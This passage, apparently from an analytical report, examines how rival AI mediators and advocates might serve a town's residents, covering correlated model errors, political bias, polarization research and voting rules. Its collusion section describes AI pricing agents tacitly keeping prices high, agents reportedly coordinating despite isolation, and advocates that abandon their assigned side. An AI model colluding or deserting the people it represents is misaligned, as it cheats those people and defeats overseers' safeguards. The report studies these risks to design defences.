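That contrast is probably too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who both say 50 percent on every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither is biased. Some of the 0.77 must come from outcomes that would have surprised any forecaster. A fair comparison would calculate the human correlation on the same questions in the same way.

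Correlated errors also weaken the case for consulting several biased advisers, because Collina and colleagues' guarantees offer much less protection when all the advisers lean the same way.

### Why the baseline matters

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect. A common baseline uses only accuracy. If two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and are otherwise unrelated, both should be right on 49 percent of questions and both wrong on 9 percent, so their results should match on 58 percent.

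Now suppose that half the questions are easy and each model gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45 percent right. Each model's overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but their results match on about 90 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, or 70 percent overall. The extra 12 points of agreement come entirely from the questions varying in difficulty.

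When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the baseline, the excess agreement in Kim and colleagues' data shrank sharply and in some cases turned slightly negative. Their definition of difficulty also covers tempting wrong answers, which attract many models whether or not the models have anything in common.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, because a question that every OpenAI model got wrong counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got such questions right. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

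The right baseline depends on what someone wants to decide. Researchers who want to know why two mediators both missed the pump house need to separate a shared blind spot from a remark that was easy to miss. The omission affects residents either way, so they need to know how often the second mediator catches what the first one missed, compared with a person doing the same job for the same money. A town can measure this by planting a minor but relevant remark in a set of invented opinions and counting how many of the candidates mention it.

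### Similar principles, different votes

Rival AIs can also have similar political outlooks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and compared them with 184 elected members of the National Council. On the main left-right axis, the models were less spread out than the members of four of the six major parties. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether it was open or closed predicted its position.

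The models differed more when Barmettler asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. One of the nine leading models refused to answer nearly every question in the main test. Among the other eight, the share of Yes votes ranged from 6 percent for Grok 4.20 to 65 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Grok and Mistral Large rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it voted with, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

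Two mediators might therefore answer a political questionnaire the same way and still treat the plot differently, if one of them regards leaving it alone as the safe choice. A town should test candidate mediators on decisions like its own. Even then, models with different frames may still vote the same way. For example, one may reject a housing plan because of its cost and another because of the pump house.

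In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) studied a task closer to choosing an agenda. They had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents, in 40 sessions. All the families covered a common core, such as protection from arbitrary termination, but beyond that each emphasized different themes. Z-AI's models, for example, devoted half their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12 percent. If this carries over to local disputes, rival mediators will agree on the obvious issues and differ on the minor ones. That would help the residents who care about the pump house, if one of the mediators happens to favor such subjects.

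### Advocates that abandon their side

An AI advocate has a side to argue, so similarity between models should matter less. But the advocate also has to stay on that side, and the German chatbot wahl.chat did not always do so. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied how well three AI advocates kept to their roles when assessing the same political statement. One criticized the statement, one stayed balanced, and a charitable one looked for the best case for it. Another AI model then read each text and judged which role it fitted.

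Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the charitable advocate, wrote 150 texts, of which only 10 percent fit the role. About half of the other texts argued against the statement. This was partly because the instructions always gave fact-check results priority over the role. When the instructions were revised to ask for a valid core or an understandable intention even when the facts were unfavorable, Claude's texts fit the role 39 percent of the time on English statements, and Mistral Large's did 67 percent of the time.

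Under the revised instructions, Claude, the charitable advocate, stayed charitable in all 44 texts where it rated the statement as verified or largely plausible, and in none of the 71 where it rated the statement as selectively distorted. The critical advocate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ended up defending the statement in all 54 texts where it had rated the facts as sound.

Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its role. However, each advocate supplied the rating that predicted its own lapse from its role, so both the rating and the text may reflect a general bias against the statement. Mistral Large judged the roles, and may also have recognized its own style of charity more easily than Claude's.

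Some of these lapses are welcome. If rents have not doubled, the housing advocate shouldn't claim that they have, but it should look for a better argument for housing rather than start arguing for the park. The results for ideologically charged statements, where people disagree about values as well as facts, are more worrying. Claude was charitable in 18 percent of its English texts about these statements, and Mistral in 66 percent. A faction whose case rests on an unpopular value could get an advocate that argues against it.

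Claude's role fidelity on German statements fell from 48 to 33 percent when Perplexity supplied the fact checks instead of Gemini. An organizer who picks the fact checker can therefore weaken one side's advocate without changing its instructions.

Advocates may also drift from their assigned positions during a debate. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran ten-round debates between AI agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. The Democrat and the neutral agent mostly kept their positions, while the Republican moved toward them. The shift was larger when the researchers announced that closing statements were next. They cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents of every affiliation drifted to the left.

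The models were small and are now old. The agents were also playing people with political views, who can reasonably change their minds in a debate, but an advocate should keep arguing for its side. The one-sided drift is still a concern for a town, because it would hurt one faction more than the other and would be worst just before the vote.

In Ricaud and Galushko's experiment, one model played every character in a session, and half the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its proposals were already cooperative before the debate began, so social pressure did not cause those votes. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94 percent of the provisions.

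Even the loyal adversaries had no measurable effect on the constitutions. The mix of themes was the same with and without a Hegemon, because the assemblies decided by majority and one vote could not block anything. By contrast, a digital rights expert supplied 36 percent of the clauses traceable to a character, while most of the others supplied about 15 percent each. The expert always spoke first, because the program loaded the characters alphabetically by file name. An advocate for the park could likewise argue faithfully throughout and change nothing if the mediator has already built its draft around whoever spoke first.

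### When does it pay advocates to cooperate?

Advocates collude when they cooperate at the residents' expense. They gain nothing by colluding if one side's gain is always exactly the other's loss. Most real contests don't quite meet that condition, because arguing and searching for evidence cost money, and both sides would like to spend less.

In the earlier town archive example, each search costs £100 and succeeds half the time. Suppose the bonus for winning is £420. If both advocates search, each wins a quarter of the time and earns £5 on average after costs. If only one searches, it wins half the time and earns £110 on average after costs. The council pays £210 on average in both cases, but gets only one search in the second.

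A single company that supplies both advocates and collects both bonuses makes £110 from one search and £10 from two, so it has a reason to skip a search even if there is only ever one vote. Two separate companies find this harder to arrange, since the one that skips its search gives up £5. But if they expect to meet again, they can take turns skipping.

Suppose each company can see whether the other has searched, and that any cheating ends the arrangement for good. Call the bonus *B* and the chance of another vote *q*. The company whose turn it is to sit out does better by keeping the arrangement if

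*q*(*B*/2 − 100) / (1 − *q*²) ≥ (*B*/4 − 100) / (1 − *q*).

The left side is what a company earns from its future turns, and the right side is what it earns if both companies search in every future vote. The condition simplifies to *q* ≥ 1 − 400/*B*. With a bonus of £420, a 5 percent chance of another vote is enough to make collusion profitable. With a bonus of £800, the chance must be at least 50 percent, because the larger bonus makes cheating more tempting. The council pays £400 on average with the larger bonus, instead of £210.

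The same reasoning explains why competing firms sometimes keep prices high. Each could win customers by charging less, but its rival would cut prices too, and both would end up worse off. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Pricing agents built on these models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly because they avoided moves that could start a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went. Jo and colleagues mention a related danger, that firms using similar pricing algorithms may keep prices up without meaning to.

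Advocates might similarly avoid exposing each other's exaggerations because each could expect the other to retaliate. But advocates paid only for winning can't both profit from this, as two sellers can from a high price. The risk is greater if the town pays them for something they can both achieve, such as high satisfaction scores or a debate without complaints.

Keeping the advocates apart may not stop them from offering the same frame. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that AI agents had coordinated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

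Similar models may give the same answer even without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
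|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Different models named the same city more than half the time when matching was the goal, without communicating. This suggests that banning messages between AI advocates would not be enough to rule out collusion. The experiment doesn't show that they would collude, though, because naming the same city is much simpler than agreeing on which arguments to leave out of a brief.

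A town could look for collusion in how the advocates behave. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as a single agent when a single goal successfully predicts its joint behavior. If two advocates attack each other over small points in every dispute but never mention the cost of AI services, their supplier's interest may predict their briefs better than either faction's does. The theory does not provide a ready-made test for advocates, and a few briefs would be far too little evidence. Advocates can also leave out the same issue without colluding, as with the contaminated soil that neither side gains by mentioning.

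### What keeps rivals different?

The simplest way to make mediators less alike is to reward them for differing. In the coordination games, this reduced matches between copies of the same model from 58 to 27 percent, which is still far above the human rate. Pairs of models that were alike without a reward also tended to remain alike when differing was rewarded. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Telling them that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

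When copies of the same model had a reason to give different answers, some models did much better than others. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 percent. Models that write out their reasoning before answering generally did better, so newer mediators may differ more easily. Having a model list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped.

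Random choice works less well for summaries because there are fewer options. If the only plausible openings are homes, green space and heritage, two mediators that choose at random will still match a third of the time. The town can instead show one mediator the other's draft, ask it to open with the most important consideration that the draft leaves out or plays down, and show residents both texts together. This makes the second mediator less independent, because it is responding to the first one's account of the dispute.

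Rewarding mediators for differing also encourages them to open with something trivial, such as the color of the fence, because that is the easiest way to be different. It would be better to reward a mediator when residents say its summary raised something relevant that the other missed.

Instructing models to be original is easy, but it probably won't achieve much by itself. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés, or to consider what most models would write and do something else, the wording became more varied. Among the answers that an AI model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

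Using models from different developers helps more reliably. Changing models reduced similarity in Davey and colleagues' data and cut matches from 27 to 9 percent in the coordination games. Using two developers also stops one company from collecting both bonuses. But accurate models from different companies still make similar mistakes, and models from different companies took similar positions on the Swiss questionnaire. A town should therefore choose the pair that performs best together on its own test cases, even if that means passing over the second-best individual model.

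Opposed rewards, where each advocate is paid only when its side wins, remove most of the shared prize that makes collusion attractive. The archive example shows that both advocates can still gain by doing less work, so the council should also check that each has done its search. Hiring advocates for one vote at a time, without promising either company the next one, makes it harder for them to take turns winning. Opposed rewards don't help when two mediators have the same blind spot. They also may not keep an advocate loyal. Dietrich's advocates changed sides when they disagreed with the statement, and a bonus for their supplier would not change what the model had learned.

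Having both advocates write at the same time, as in one version of Carro and colleagues' debates, also keeps each from adjusting its brief to the other's within a round, but they can still adjust in the next round or at the next vote.

Dietrich's revised instructions told the advocate to work out the valid core of a position by itself. The faction that holds the position can instead brief the advocate on it. Two residents who remember the pump house in use can explain why it matters to them, so the advocate has something to say that doesn't depend on the model's own opinion of heritage. Habermolt provides limited support for this, since its agents' opinions were more varied when they had interviewed their users first.

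The faction should also approve each brief before the town publishes it. Its members will notice a change of side sooner than an AI classifier would, and they have the strongest reason to object. This works only for people who belong to a faction and have time to read the briefs. The town would have to pay someone to review the briefs for a group as loose as the four park supporters.

*Human-written frames.* The town could ask each resident, before any AI system has summarized anything, to write one sentence on what the decision is mainly about. Every mediator would have to print these sentences unchanged, because AI systems that relay a text tend to drop its minor points, as Ghafouri and Ferrara found. If one resident mentioned the pump house, all nine would read about it, even if every mediator would have left it out.

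People share frames too, especially if they read the same local newspaper. They may also ask a chatbot to write the sentence for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers as a baseline but left them out because they suspected that most came from AI. The residents could avoid using chatbots by writing their sentences by hand at the start of a meeting, before anyone takes out a phone.

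## Do opposing advocates polarize a group?

Keeping rival AI systems different may also polarize the group. If a housing advocate and a park advocate argue hard for weeks, the nine residents could end up disagreeing more than they did at the start, or stop speaking to one another.

*Attitude polarization*, in which people's positions on an issue move apart, is a separate harm from *affective polarization*, in which people come to like the other side less compared with their own. One can rise while the other falls. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* argues that news stories about a deeply divided public lead readers to dislike the division and moderate their own positions, but also drive their feelings about the two parties further apart.

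### Do people harden after hearing both sides?

The classic reason for worry is a 1979 experiment by psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 48 Stanford students, half for the death penalty and half against it, two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it doesn't. Students thought the study that supported their own view was better done and more convincing. When the researchers asked how their opinions had changed, supporters said they favored the death penalty more, and opponents said they opposed it more. If people generally react like this, two good advocates will push a divided group further apart.

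The finding about how students rated the studies has held up, but the finding about polarization has not. The experiment had no comparison group and relied on students to judge how their own opinions had changed. Later replications that measured opinions before and after found no polarization.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, randomly assigned people to different mixes of evidence or argument about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Nearly all the estimated effects were in the direction of the information, whichever side people had started on. Reading two studies that found the death penalty had a deterrent effect, instead of two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Yet when 118 people who had read one study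 of each kind were asked the 1979 question about how their views had changed, they still reported moving apart. An *Errata* note corrects eight errors in the article, none of which changes its conclusion.

Evidence can widen the gap between two people even when neither reacts against it. Suppose one resident rates the park 3 out of 7 and another rates it 5. After they read a good brief for the park, the first still rates it 3, but the second now rates it 6. Their ratings are now three points apart instead of two.

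Something similar may have happened in the minimum wage experiment, where people watched two short videos. Opinions varied more among those who saw one pair of opposed presenters, which included former US labor secretary Robert Reich (standard deviation 2.09 on a seven-point scale), than among those who saw videos with no argument (1.64). The other three opposed pairs produced smaller increases or none, so this is only a hint that rival advocates can widen disagreement.

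### Following the party instead of the argument

Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from research on *party cues*, which are signs of a political party's position. A cue can push the opinions of the two parties' supporters in opposite directions, because each group follows its own party. It can also encourage *motivated reasoning*, in which people judge an argument by whether it leads to the conclusion they want.

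James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested party cues alongside arguments in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). Participants read strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. Some also read that the parties leaned different ways but were not far apart, and that each had members on both sides. Others read that the parties were far apart and mostly united. People who read that the parties were not far apart followed the stronger argument, even against their own party. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in the opinions they formed.

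A town that introduces "the housing side's AI" and "the park side's AI" could produce the stark version by accident. Residents would learn from the names that there are two sides and which brief comes from theirs. If the local parties have taken positions on the plot, the names work as party cues. If they haven't, the effect is probably weaker, though people who had never seen themselves as on a side might start to.

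### Does a warning of bias protect people?

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the best test of such a cue on an AI system. Each of its 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds over three rounds and was instructed not to invent evidence.

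Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same claim about the training data, along with details linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party, and saw a photo of him with one of its leading politicians.

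| Message before the chat | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Bias toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the details and photo | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had no clear effect. The strongest partisan warning cut the share of people who gave up the mistaken belief entirely from 34 to 22 percent. It also led people to write and argue back more, with little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or lost interest.

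This chatbot was defending positions that most economists accept, so the extra resistance mostly kept people from correcting their mistakes. A town might still hope residents would argue back against a partisan source. The warning would have helped as much against a misleading advocate as it hurt here, because it identified the chatbot's side but not whether the chatbot was right.

The average participant still moved toward the chatbot's position after the warnings, so it would be too strong to say that the warnings hardened people. But when two advocates compete, discounting only one of them could be enough to push people apart. Suppose each brief, read without labels, moves a reader 4 points toward its side on a 100-point scale, so the two cancel out. With party labels, readers discount the other party's brief by 28 percent and accept their own party's in full. Each reader then moves 4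 points toward their own side and 2.88 back, a net shift of 1.12. Two readers from opposite parties end up 2.24 points further apart, even though each brief persuaded both of them.

That calculation assumes that the effects can be added together, which nobody has tested with rival AI advocates. It does show why the kind of label matters. A party label gives readers a reason to discount only one of the briefs, whereas a notice that a text is meant to persuade gives every reader the same reason to discount both.

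### What happens when people talk to an opposing chatbot?

Most of the AI experiments on polarization are more reassuring. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of polarization among 527 Americans. Of these, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 about topics such as voting by mail, and 58 wrote an essay instead. The researchers told some people to defend their own view and others to argue against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side. In half the conversations it debated to win, and in the other half it looked for common ground.

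People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side's position than people who argued against their own view. The gap between their ratings of people on each side of the issue also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more. A combative chatbot did no detectable harm among those defending their own view, whose rating gap fell by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a cooperative discussion. This is good evidence that adversarial argument with an AI system doesn't necessarily create hostility, although the chatbot ended even its debates by commenting on the merits of the person's arguments, which a real advocate might not do.

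The improvement in feelings did not last until the second session two weeks later, and it did not bring stronger support for democratic norms. Among people who had defended their own view, that support declined relative to the essay group. The decline may partly reflect the questionnaire, since 44 percent of participants began with the highest possible score, so their scores could not rise.

In the first wave of the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and, whichever party it claimed, either agreed or disagreed with them. The experiment measured affective polarization as the gap between how warmly people rated the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100.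 This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. The table compares the other three versions of the chatbot with the one that claimed the person's own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party and position | Gap in warmth between the parties | Satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

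Agreement from the other party reduced polarization most, mainly by making people feel warmer toward that party. It also reduced the perceived distance between the two parties on the issue by 9.6 points. Disagreement from people's own party narrowed the gap in warmth mostly by making them colder toward their own party, which is a less attractive way to reduce polarization. No version made people's own positions more or less extreme. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

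The last row, where the chatbot belongs to the other party and disagrees, corresponds to an ordinary opposing advocate. Even that chatbot did not make people more hostile than the friendly one. But the improvement disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They also suspect that its instructions to stay civil helped. Every group had a conversation, so the friendly chatbot may also have widened the gap and made the others look better by comparison.

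Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied what happens when people talk to a chatbot and then to another person. Eighty-three students first talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment. The chatbot opposed them, agreed with them or gave both sides. They then discussed the topic with a research assistant, whom they believed was another participant. The research assistant disagreed with them from a script, then moved toward consensus.

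After the opposing chatbot, 59 percent of participants changed their stated position, compared with 31 percent after the balanced one and 33 percent after the agreeing one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Some of these changes must be noise, because a third of participants changed position even when the chatbot agreed with everything they said. A move to "not sure" also counted as a change, so the figures show openness rather than convergence. The study did not measure affective polarization.

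The later conversations did not become noticeably more quarrelsome. People disagreed openly in 14 percent of exchanges after the opposing chatbot and 11 percent after the balanced one. They trusted the opposing chatbot less than the balanced one (4.6 versus 5.5 out of 7), and some thought it unreliable because it switched sides when they did. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with a fixed viewpoint, which would be close to a set of AI advocates.

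In all these experiments, one person talked with one chatbot. Someone who hears only the other side's case has good reason to soften their view, but residents with rival advocates also hear the best case for what they already believe. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people argued against their own view with a chatbot that eloquently defended that view. They ended with less understanding of the other side than people who had written the same kind of essay alone. An advocate for a resident's own side might likewise undo part of the opposing advocate's effect.

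There is less evidence on groups and on pairs of advocates. Neither Lee and colleagues' group experiment nor Rahman and colleagues' study of debates about COVID-19 measured whether people came to dislike the other side.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Researchers who want to reduce polarization have to decide what an unpolarized opinion is. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) defined it as the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, with 811 Americans, the midpoint was keeping US support for Ukraine at its current level. A chatbot instructed to move people to that position reduced attitude polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and a significant effect remained a month later. Most measures of affective polarization barely changed.

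The comparison makes the persuasive chatbot look better than it is, because Walter had told the control chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing views. The target is a larger problem, because the nine residents would score perfectly on a scale from "build homes" to "plant a park" if they all agreed to leave the plot empty, even though none of them wanted an empty plot.

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that disagreement should stay visible. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. A democracy can't remove such conflicts, so it lets people lose a vote, keep their standing as an opposition and try again. Wichers objects that the Habermas Machine, whose groups became less divided, treats agreement as success before anyone has decided that agreement is the aim.

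Her preferred example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions before a 2026 election. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. The chatbot helped Team Mirai find a substantial minority who doubted the idea. The party chose to represent them and won 11 seats. Team Mirai did not use the chatbot to produce agreement, and it had to defend its choice to voters, who could reject it.

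Wichers goes too far when she says that giving an AI system a better objective can't fix this problem. A developer could reward a system for describing a disagreement accurately, and she herself recommends using AI to map conflicts. But her argument is a strong reason not to count every increase in attitude polarization as damage. If the residents learn from the advocates that they care about different things, their positions may move apart because they understand the choice better.

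The same defense doesn't cover affective polarization. Losing and trying again works only if the losers expect the winners to treat them fairly, which is harder to expect from people they despise. A town that wants to know whether its advocates are doing harm should therefore ask residents whether they could explain the other side's reasons and would accept losing to it, rather than rely on how close the vote was.

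### Separating the arguments from the teams

The simplest precaution is to name each brief after the plan it supports, such as "the case for housing", and leave out parties, sponsors and logos. This should work reasonably well for a pump house, where no party has a position. It would do little for abortion or gun control, because people can guess the party from the argument.

Leaving out the sponsor also hides facts that residents may fairly want to know, such as whether the builder paid for the housing brief. The town could label both briefs as advocacy and list the sponsors on a separate page that residents see after reading the briefs but before voting. Residents could still discount a brief because of its sponsor, but they would have read its arguments first.

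A supplier's name can also signal a political party, as the photo of OpenAI's chief executive did. If the town buys both advocates from one company, residents won't see the contest as one company's politics against another's, but the advocates are more likely to overlook the same things. If the town uses two suppliers to reduce that risk, it can have each supplier's model write one brief for housing and one for the park, so that neither company is associated with one side.

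Rival mediators don't use faction names, since each one writes for all nine residents. They are the safer choice where party conflict is already bitter. But nobody is assigned to make the strongest case for an unpopular position, and Wichers wants to protect the friction that such a case creates.

Another approach is to keep the labels but show that people on each side hold mixed views. In Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's experiment, people still followed the better argument when they read that each party had members on both sides of the issue. Kim and colleagues found that agreement from the other party warmed people's feelings more than anything else they tested. A town could ask the two housing supporters who love old buildings to say so in the housing brief, and ask a park supporter to explain what the other side gets right about rents. These supporters have to be real people who hold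 those views. An AI system playing an imaginary park supporter who likes the housing plan might produce the same warmth, but residents would be right to feel cheated when they found out.

Before any public meeting, the town could also have each resident defend their own view in a conversation with the other side's advocate, as participants did in Zhu and colleagues' study. This arrangement is closest to what researchers have tested. The improvement in feelings wore off within two weeks, so the conversations should take place shortly before the meeting. Any rule that advocates must publish their arguments should also cover these private conversations.

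## What happens when there are more frames and options than people can take in?

Every brief, reply and published conversation adds to what the nine residents have to read before they vote. Competition can expose a framing choice only to people who read both versions. A longer list of options can also change the result of a vote, even if everybody reads all of it.

### How much would several AI systems write?

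In the live discussions of the charity experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per five-minute round when it had only a short, general prompt, while the three people together wrote about 116. The table is based on the averages that Parisi and colleagues recorded and on the assumption that each added system would write as much as one did alone. Reading times are calculated at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults.

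| Facilitator | Words from one | Words from two | Words from three | Minutes to read three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, short prompt | 579 | 1,158 | 1,737 | 7.2 |
| Gemini, short prompt | 539 | 1,077 | 1,616 | 6.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, short prompt | 226 | 452 | 679 | 2.8 |
| Gemini, told to summarize | 186 | 372 | 558 | 2.3 |
| Gemini, told to watch for failures | 120 | 240 | 360 | 1.5 |

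With two systems like Gemini on the short prompt, reading everything, including the people's messages, would take the whole five minutes and leave no time to write. The actual reading time could be longer if the rivals answered each other, or shorter if they took turns.

The last two rows show that the town has some control over how much the model writes. They come from a separate study with different participants but the same model, and giving it a specific job cut its output by about two thirds or more. Even then, 71 participants asked for the summarizing facilitator to interrupt less, and 46 complained about the other facilitator's interruptions or long messages.

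Competition might push the amount of text back up. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. Length may not have been the reason, but a town that picks mediators by popularity could reward the wordiest. It could instead set a combined word limit for all the AI systems, so that adding a rival shortens everyone's texts.

### Does a longer list make people choose badly?

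Psychologists call the harm from having too many options *choice overload*. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In a Californian supermarket, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted 60 percent of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40 percent. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. The smaller display therefore sold jam to about 12 percent of passers-by, and the larger one to about 2 percent. In another experiment, 74 percent of students handed in an optional essay when they had 6 topics to choose from, compared with 60 percent when they had 30.

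Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.12). A repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket, with about twice as many shoppers, found no harm from the larger display.

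An average near zero can hide harm in some situations and benefits in others. The results varied more than chance would explain, and people who knew the subject or already had clear preferences did better with more options. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely. The overall effect was significant once they accounted for these conditions. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) review what each condition involves in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*. The last two columns of the table apply the conditions to group statements, which neither analysis studied.

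| Condition | How it could arise with group statements | What the town could do |
|---|---|---|
| The options are hard to compare | One statement discusses rents, another shade and a third the pump house | Have every statement cover the same points in the same order |
| The task is difficult | Residents have five minutes, or must defend their choice in public | Send the statements out early and keep the vote secret |
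| People are unsure what they want | Residents had not thought about heritage before | Let them discuss the issues before they see the statements |
| People want to minimize effort | Residents want the meeting to end | Ask for a ranking of a few statements |

Time pressure may matter a great deal. Scheibehenne and colleagues included an experiment on choosing chocolates in which the harm from a larger selection was 1.21 standard deviations when people had to hurry and 0.08 when they didn't. But each figure comes from only 21 people.

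Grouping the options also helps, even under labels as uninformative as "A" and "B". A town could group a long list this way to make it manageable without suggesting what the dispute is about.

None of this shows that a fourth or fifth statement would overwhelm anybody, since even the "small" selections in the 2010 analysis had seven options on average, and the large ones had 34. Overload is a more realistic concern on a platform where every resident's agent can add a statement, and it would affect some residents more than others. The three firm housing supporters could find their favorite in a list of 30, but the two who also care about old buildings would have to weigh many combinations. If those two gave up and didn't vote, a 5 to 4 majority for housing would become a 4 to 3 majority for the park.

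A mediator could help by recommending which statements to read first. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) explains overload as the fear of spending effort on the wrong options, and its model suggests that recommendations can reduce overload by steering the choice. To relieve overload this way, the town would have to give the mediator back some of its framing power.

### When similar statements split the vote

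Two nearly identical housing statements from rival mediators can split the five housing supporters 3 to 2, as the tower block and the terraced houses did. The park statement then wins with four votes if the town counts only first choices.

Under this rule, park supporters have a reason to submit an extra housing statement themselves. Other rules can instead reward a side for submitting extra statements of its own. Suppose the town gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, and the park side submits two park statements. All four park supporters and all five housing supporters rank the first park statement above the second. The housing statement gets 10 points from its five supporters. The first park statement gets 8 points from the park supporters and 5 from the housing supporters, and wins with 13.

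The designers of the Habermas Machine chose the Schulze method for its independence of clones, a property that protects against both tricks. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed the property in 1987, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives the exact definition for pairs of options. Two options are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule has *independence of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether any option outside the pair wins. If either clone was winning, the one that remains must win. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) treats this property as a barrier to strategic nomination, which the park supporters attempt when they submit an extra statement.

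*Instant runoff* has this property. Voters rank the options, and the rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first choices. In the example with two housing statements, it eliminates the one with two first choices, and those votes move to the other housing statement, which beats the park 5 to 4. The Schulze method also elects one of the housing statements, since each beats the park 5 to 4.

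Tideman also designed a rule, *ranked pairs*, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. His original version failed the clone test in a few cases. According to *Split Cycle* (2020), Thomas Zavist and Tideman repaired it in 1989 by using one voter's ranking to break ties. The tie-break matters in a group of nine, because majorities of equal size are common and somebody has to choose that voter. Tideman later suggested running the count once with each voter as the tie-breaker and treating every resulting winner as tied.

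### When the statements are only nearly alike

Real statements are rarely perfect clones. The original housing plan and the plan to convert the pump house into flats both provide homes, but the residents who care about heritage see a large difference. With the weights from the earlier examples, the rankings are:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three housing supporters | Original housing | Flats | Park |
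| Two housing supporters who care about heritage | Flats | Park | Original housing |
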